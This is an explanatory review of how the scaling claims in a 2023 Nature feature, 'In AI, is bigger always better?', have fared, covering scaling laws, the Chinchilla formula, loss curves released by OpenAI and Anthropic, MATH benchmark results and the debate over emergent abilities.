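# "In AI, is bigger always better?": the 2023 Nature feature and how its scaling claims have fared

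## What the feature reported and the ideas it rests on

"In AI, is bigger always better?" is a news feature about large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy (2023) wrote it for *Nature*, which printed it as *In AI, Is Bigger Better?* (volume 615, issue 7951, pages 202–205), with a copyright date of 9 March 2023. Five days later OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a much stronger model than any available to him when he wrote. The feature covers a dispute among researchers and contains no new experiments, so whether its claims have held up depends on the studies behind it and on later ones.

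ChatGPT correctly answered just 26% of a sample of questions from MATH, a set of secondary-school-level mathematical problems. Minerva, a Google model, did far better. Ananthaswamy read Minerva's results as a hint that supported some researchers' long-held suspicion that larger models trained on more data may solve problems that seem to demand reasoning, even though they only recognise patterns. He also reported that the models are expensive, use huge amounts of energy, produce text that people cannot trust, and might worsen the spread of misinformation. Some scientists wanted leaner systems. He also reported the caveat that more than one "power law" sometimes governs how performance changes with model size.

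### Predicting the next word

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. The network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word.

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), uses the example phrase "the cat jumped on the". Given this phrase, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text continues with "table", the model's error on that token is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave "table". The error is one bit if that probability was one half, three bits if it was one in eight, and about ten bits if it was one in a thousand. Training then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction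 that would have made "table" more likely. Developers can use such enormous quantities of text because nobody has to label it, since the correct answer is the next token.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The average error per token is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Researchers measure the loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training text just by memorising it.

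After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at tasks and strengthen the behaviour that succeeded. They can also let a finished model use more computation on each answer, known as test-time compute, for instance by writing a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts. Either method can improve a model's abilities without any change to its pretraining, which makes it harder to tell what size alone has achieved.

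### Three meanings of "bigger"

"Bigger" can mean more parameters, more training text or more computation during training. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* lists all three in one sentence about models "increasing in size", and most discussions also don't distinguish between them.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, has 175 billion, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better* put the models behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard at well over 100 billion parameters.

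Data means the number of tokens in the training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the product of the parameter count and the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. This matches Gwern's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, since one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold every year since the early 2010s, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) reports in *AI's Scale*.

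Parameters, data and compute often grow together, but they need not. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text, with a similar amount of compute. Which model is bigger depends on what one counts. More training text can also make a model worse. MacKenzie spoke to Lonneke van der Plas, a language-processing specialist who works on Maltese, which has about half a million native speakers. Much of the Maltese on the internet is bad machine translation, and she finds that a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on carefully selected text.

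### From prediction to reasoning

For decades neural networks did somewhat worse than rival methods. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading proponents, suspected that the algorithms were at fault, but "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale", he told Wired in 2019. MacKenzie places the turning point in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, and its error rate was 40% lower than that of the best conventional rival. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that language models' predictions also improved smoothly with more parameters, data and compute. Researchers call these results the Kaplan scaling laws, after the paper's first author. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the company's faith that the improvement would not stop as "like, religious".

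In response to GPT-3, Gwern argued for a link between better prediction and reasoning by tracing what a model has to learn as its error falls. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces this to around 5, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words appear together ("Washington" may appear near "Jefferson") takes it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny. For example, one sentence might require predicting whether Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" or "he" likes sweet things. A model that always gets such pronouns right beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character.

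People who play the same guessing game reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern estimated that the best models of the time were more than 0.4 bits behind. The gap consists of everything the models still got wrong. They could miss, for example, that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, or that the steps of an essay should lead to its conclusion. It is hard to see how a model could get all of this right, as closing the gap would require, without something that deserves to be called reasoning.

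Gwern uses addition to explain why training would find the reasoning rather than a mass of memorised answers. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would take to encode the method of adding, so memorising is easier at first. But a very large body of text contains far more sums than any lookup table can hold, and past some point learning the method becomes the most compact way to predict them all.

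Gwern knew the argument was conditional. It describes what a near-perfect predictor would have to know, but leaves open whether any feasible training run would produce one. There might not be enough text in the world, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning the logic. Gwern also considers whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that these abilities would arrive where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." If a whole grammatical skill, as in the pronoun example, is worth less than 0.02 bits, then a smoothly falling loss curve reveals very little about which skills a model has learned.

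### Four claims and what could settle them

The debate of 2023 contains four claims that later evidence can test:

- Prediction error falls predictably with scale.
- Scale brings reasoning.
- No amount of scale lets a model handle problems that are new to it.
- The costs of large models call for smaller systems.

Few people now dispute the general direction of the claim about prediction error. The AI researcher Beren writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that people often think of scaling laws as "obvious and almost trivial". A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs, that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. It is usually a power law, y = axᵏ, where y is the loss, x is the scale, and k is a negative constant that sets how fast the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite experiments on images, language and sound in which k lay between −0.07 and −0.35. A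 tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by about 15% when k is −0.07 and by about 55% when it is −0.35. Each further cut of the same proportion needs another tenfold increase, so returns diminish even when the law holds perfectly. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example that cutting error from 3% to 2% can take ten times the data or compute.

A series of training runs could settle this claim. Researchers fit the curve to small models, record the loss they expect from a much larger one, and then train it. If the loss flattens out early, the law has failed. A curve fitted after the runs are finished is weak evidence because of the caveat about multiple power laws. If the curve may bend at points nobody foresaw, some combination of power laws will fit almost any set of results. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the claim is testable but call it uninteresting,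 because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. This seems a little harsh, since they also describe how engineers use scaling laws to choose a design on small models and avoid expensive failures.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin mainly criticize the claim that new abilities appear as the loss falls. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) lists "qualitative leaps in capability as the models scale" among the surprising things about these systems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that if such leaps are unpredictable by definition, no result could count against the claim that they happen. They ask researchers to name in advance the ability and the scale at which they expect it. The claim about reasoning is less open to this objection, because mathematical problem-solving is a definite ability that researchers can measure with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing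 models.

A fair test would compare models that differ only in scale, on problems that were absent from their training text. The contrast between Minerva and ChatGPT does not meet this standard, because Google had given Minerva extra training on mathematical and scientific writing. Gains since 2023 are also hard to attribute to scale, since reinforcement learning and test-time compute may account for much of them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin question the tests themselves. They point out that people who score well on an IQ test tend to have other abilities too, and that nobody has shown the same for language models. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

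The two camps of the time disagreed sharply about unfamiliar problems. In 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!", meaning that AI needed more data, more efficiency and bigger servers, but no new paradigm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that scaling is an empirical observation, with no guarantee that it will continue. He had first raised his doubts that March, as he recalls in Fortune (2025). The AI researcher François Chollet went further, arguing in remarks collected as *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* that the models retrieve memorised templates, whereas real reasoning puts together a new method for an unfamiliar task.

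Testing cannot prove that no amount of scale will be enough, because after any failure someone can propose a larger model. One clear success would refute the claim, provided that the problems were new, which in practice means that their makers had kept them off the internet. Even then, the two sides could disagree about why the model had succeeded if it needed heavy reinforcement learning and a great deal of test-time compute. A believer in scale will count these as more scale, and a sceptic may count them as the missing new ingredient.

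The claim about costs is partly measurable, but it also depends on a judgement about what is worth the cost. Researchers can estimate the energy and emissions of a training run, as Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) did in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, and can add those from answering users' questions afterwards. They can also check whether a small model does a given job as well as a large one. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) takes this approach and finds that in certain contexts scale is not associated with better performance. If that is true of most uses, the case for smaller systems is strong however the most advanced models develop.

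Gwern had already given the opposing view in 2020. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to train, which is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for a government, and "it is easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". On that view, a model's cost should be judged against what the money bought, and building an expensive model may make it possible to build a cheaper one later. Evidence that small models can now do what only large ones could do a few years ago would therefore support both sides, unless it also showed whether anyone could have built the small ones first.

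## Evidence from training runs: how prediction error falls with scale

The claim that prediction error falls predictably with scale began with experiments on fairly small models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many networks of the same basic design on one collection of web text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, with exponents of −0.076, −0.095 and −0.050. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. A network's proportions, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, had little effect on the loss.

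### How to divide a fixed budget

On a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into making the model larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years followed this pattern. Gopher had 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

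Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets. The loss was lowest at a middle size, because a smaller model could not learn enough from its text and a larger one used up the budget before it had trained on enough text. The best size grew roughly with the square root of compute, so ten times the budget called for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

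*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result, then removed possible causes of the disagreement one at a time. Three of them mattered: Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of its compute count, had used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and had not tuned its training settings to each model size. All three distort the results for the smallest models most, and a small error there becomes a large one after extrapolation to models thousands of times bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, but this was not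 the main cause of the disagreement.

### The Chinchilla formula

The DeepMind team also fitted a single formula to its runs:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits, and e^(−L) is the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token.

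| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss, published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Loss, corrected constants | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's data penalty was almost five times its size penalty, so it had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its size penalty a little, but its additional training text lowered its data penalty by much more. The net effect was a small increase in the probability given to the correct token, from about 13.6% to 14.4%, but Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection.

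The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), for which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper. The published formula did not fit those points well, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants give an optimal model of about 33 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, far from what DeepMind built. The corrected constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the real Chinchilla.

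The published constants also implied that even a model with infinitely many parameters, trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, would only reach a prediction error of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, a model with about 2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla when trained on those tokens, but it would need roughly seven times the compute. Under the corrected formula, each tenfold increase in compute, if divided well between parameters and training data, removes about a third of the error that remains above the floor.

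OpenAI had meanwhile run a suitable test of this claim. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code excluded from training, and the prediction was accurate. Since the small models shared GPT-4's training method, this is good evidence about the effect of scale itself, at least over that range.

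### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

Todd recalls in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people in 2024 were saying pretraining was hitting a wall. That November, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Such reports could mean that loss had stopped following the fitted curves, or that the curves still held but the next improvement was too small or too expensive to impress anyone, as a power law would predict.

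GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time. The team behind it relied less on public benchmarks, because the questions or close variants of them often appear in training data. It preferred to measure loss on the company's own code, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. Outsiders did not learn how the model had done on this measure until November 2026.

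### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to use loss as a common measure when they agree on safety standards, and he accepted that the figures would help competitors. The losses are for 13 models, measured on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and recent models are below 0.8. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more exact values for several other models.

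| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 48% |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 mainly because code is more regular than ordinary text, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The rise from 40% to 47% compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.761 makes the correct text about three million times more probable. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability reaches 50%.

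The figures partly support the reports of a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and he attributes its lower loss to its larger size. OpenAI's pretraining therefore made little progress over that period, but the one much larger model did predict better, so it's hard to argue that scaling had stopped working.

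The plateau did not last. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the chart as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the points. Its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. According to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

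Loss fell unevenly over the period the slow line covers. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, then hardly changed for years, except with GPT-4.5. From GPT-4's release to GPT-6.2 Astra's, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice METR's slow rate and about a quarter of its fast one. The sevenfold figure is therefore due in good part to the earlier plateau.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

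Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That increase equals more than two years of progress at METR's slow rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden real improvement in 2024 and exaggerated the later acceleration, though it could not by itself produce the steep fall of 2026.

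The problem is worse when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its loss per token is lower for the same quality of prediction. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. One standard adjustment is to divide the total error by the number of characters or bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

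OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. One company's code is certainly a narrow test. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the things developers adjust, and a larger share could improve these scores without improving predictions of novels or legal documents as much. According to 机器之心, Anthropic warns that a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and get a worse loss without weakening the finished model.

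A second company's loss curve provides a partial check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, gives Anthropic's losses. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, set out the first scaling laws in a 2020 paper. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, later reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

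According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Anthropic's curve makes it unlikely that the continued fall in OpenAI's loss is just a quirk of OpenAI's test set, but it gives much weaker support to a sevenfold acceleration.

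### Size, better methods or catching up

OpenAI's sudden improvement may have been a matter of making up lost ground. gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost the same month as METR's break. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements together, and then trained at larger scale on computing power it already had. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

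The backlog explanation fits the long plateau well, and it would explain why the bend is gentler for Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling before 2026. It also implies that the fast rate should fade once the backlog is gone. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks another large wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. The unreleased November model, whose loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but a few months of data are not enough to tell which view is right.

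The charts cannot show how much of the improvement came from scale, because they plot loss against date. A scaling law assumes a constant method, but between 2022 and 2026 the developers changed their methods and training text as well as their budgets. The bend in OpenAI's curve is therefore not an example of the multiple power laws mentioned in Ananthaswamy's feature, and the continued fall does not test the Chinchilla formula. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would make the effect of scale much clearer.

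Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish reported by 机器之心. McCandlish was Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and is now also at Anthropic. These models used up to 300 times GPT-3's compute, but Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate it would have risen from GPT-3's level to more than 10²⁷ operations by 2026. This is evidence against size as the main cause of recent gains. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which he says have made the compute of a single training run a poor guide to a model's ability.

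Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the gains from better data and methods in a small experiment. They took one published training recipe and one public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Losses on different training texts are not fairly comparable, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the methods of 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute that those of 2019 needed for the same result. The experiment used ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations, and some improvements may help more or less at full scale. Still, gains of this size mean that a chart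 of loss against time cannot separate the effect of scale from the effects of better data and methods.

### Falling loss and rising ability

Faster improvement in loss has not brought an equally visible jump in measured ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no break like the one in OpenAI's loss, and neither does METR's own index. In a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance in long chains of reasoning. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in that skill during the plateau and mainly in prediction afterwards, the capability index could rise steadily throughout. This hypothesis fits the comparison in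 *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) between GPT-4o and the later o3, which had almost the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, largely because of reinforcement learning.

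## Evidence from tests: mathematics, sudden gains and unfamiliar problems

Better prediction matters to the 2023 debate only if it brings better reasoning. Ananthaswamy found a hint that it does in mathematics, where Minerva far outscored ChatGPT on the MATH benchmark.

### What the MATH scores measured

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from secondary-school competitions. In one of them, Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble, plus three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. Two yellows make one pair, and any two of the four colours make six more, so the answer is 7. Every problem has a short, unique answer, so a program can do the marking.

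The language models of the time got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Scores rose so slowly with model size that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the field needed new algorithms. Fifteen months later Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3%.

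Most of that gain did not come from size. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took three sizes of the general language model PaLM and trained them further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They also tried majority voting, in which a model answers each problem many times (64 for the largest model, 256 for the others) and submits its most common answer. Voting helps because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so wrong answers are less likely to match each other.

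| Parameters | General model | With mathematical training | With training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Among the general models, the largest had more than 60 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 7 points higher. Mathematical training added 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added another 17. The smallest model with mathematical training beat the largest without it. On this evidence, Hendrycks and colleagues were badly wrong about how soon a model would reach 40%, but right that size alone would not be enough.

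Size did make the other methods more effective. Mathematical training added 13 points to the smallest model's score and 23 to the middle one's. The table probably understates the benefit for the largest model, which was trained on only 26 billion tokens in this extra stage, compared with 109 billion for the middle model. The relative importance of size and mathematical training also depends on the test. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the general models' scores rose with size from 4% to 33% to 57%, and mathematical training added just two points to the largest model's score.

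The comparison with ChatGPT is even harder to interpret. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) gave it 138 problems from MATH and rated the answers by hand. The version of 9 January 2023 earned full marks on 29%, close to the 26% in Ananthaswamy's feature. But ChatGPT had one attempt at each problem, and Minerva scored 33.6% with one attempt. A sample of 138 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the two models may have been equally good. GPT-4 earned full marks on 70% of 40 problems selected from these, but OpenAI did not publish the model's size, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of scale either.

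Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They took 100 problems that the middle-sized model had solved with high confidence, searched the mathematical web pages for them, and found none. They then changed the wording or the numbers in twenty solved problems, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. About 8% of correct answers overall, and 30% at the hardest level, rested on faulty reasoning.

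The results on addition are more mixed. The largest Minerva model got more than 80% of ten-digit sums right. There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise, so it must have learned some of the method, as Gwern's argument about addition predicts. On 18-digit sums, however, it got only a little over 20% right. With a constant error rate per digit, it would have got about two-thirds right, so whatever method it had learned became less reliable per digit as the sums grew longer.

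### Reasoning models and new proofs

Minerva's voting was a crude use of test-time compute. Its successors, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, combine a longer search for the answer with reinforcement learning, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Mathematics suits this training because a program can score millions of attempts without human help.

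GPT-4 still failed the olympiad questions that Frieder and colleagues gave it in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3% on *MathNet* (2026), a set of 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the later GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

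By then models were also solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The models could not have copied the proof from their training text, because none existed. This is strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat solutions they have seen. It is little evidence about the effect of size, though, because the proof doesn't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning each contributed.

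### Models with equal loss

One way to separate these causes is to compare models that have the same loss, meaning that they predict text equally well. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, did this for pretraining alone, with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. When trained on the same text, models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tests, regardless of size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work that found the same result across different model designs and even different tokenizers, again with the training text held fixed. During pretraining, then, size seems to help by lowering the loss, and a small model that reaches the same loss by training for longer is just as able.

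The rule stops holding once developers add other kinds of training, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 showed. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its loss before the later training. At equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at equal loss was 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

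Roughly half of the recent progress in open models therefore came without better prediction. The other half accompanied lower loss, which can come from better training text as well as greater size, so size alone probably explains less than half. The estimate uses release date as a proxy for everything developers changed after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of the progress without better prediction came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. The result was similar for loss on web text and on code, which reduces the concern about OpenAI's code-only test.

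### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where ability apparently did not improve as smoothly as loss does. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. Berti and colleagues recount a well-known case in which versions of GPT-3 with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right.

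Another example from Wei and colleagues is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. PaLM, which has the same general design, did better than chance, but only when scaled to 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also found that asking a model to write out its steps helped only models with more than about 100 billion parameters. That may be why Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that writing out solutions lowered scores.

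Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates the jump. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

If every token in a ten-token answer must be right, a model with 50% accuracy per token scores 0.1%, which looks like zero on a test of a few hundred questions. At 80% accuracy it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Accuracy per token can therefore improve steadily while the test score stays flat and then rises sharply. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is untrue, but the curve still resembles the published ones.

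They tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave credit for each correct digit, the jumps became smooth curves. When they still required the whole answer to be correct but used many more questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

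This accounts for many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can reward answers that are far off. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under graded scores.

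Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance differences between training runs could explain sudden gains, a possibility both camps had missed. They trained hundreds of small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The networks practised addition on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but a researcher who trained only one network per size would see a sudden jump at the first size where the run happened to succeed. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous score, so the scoring rule had not created them.

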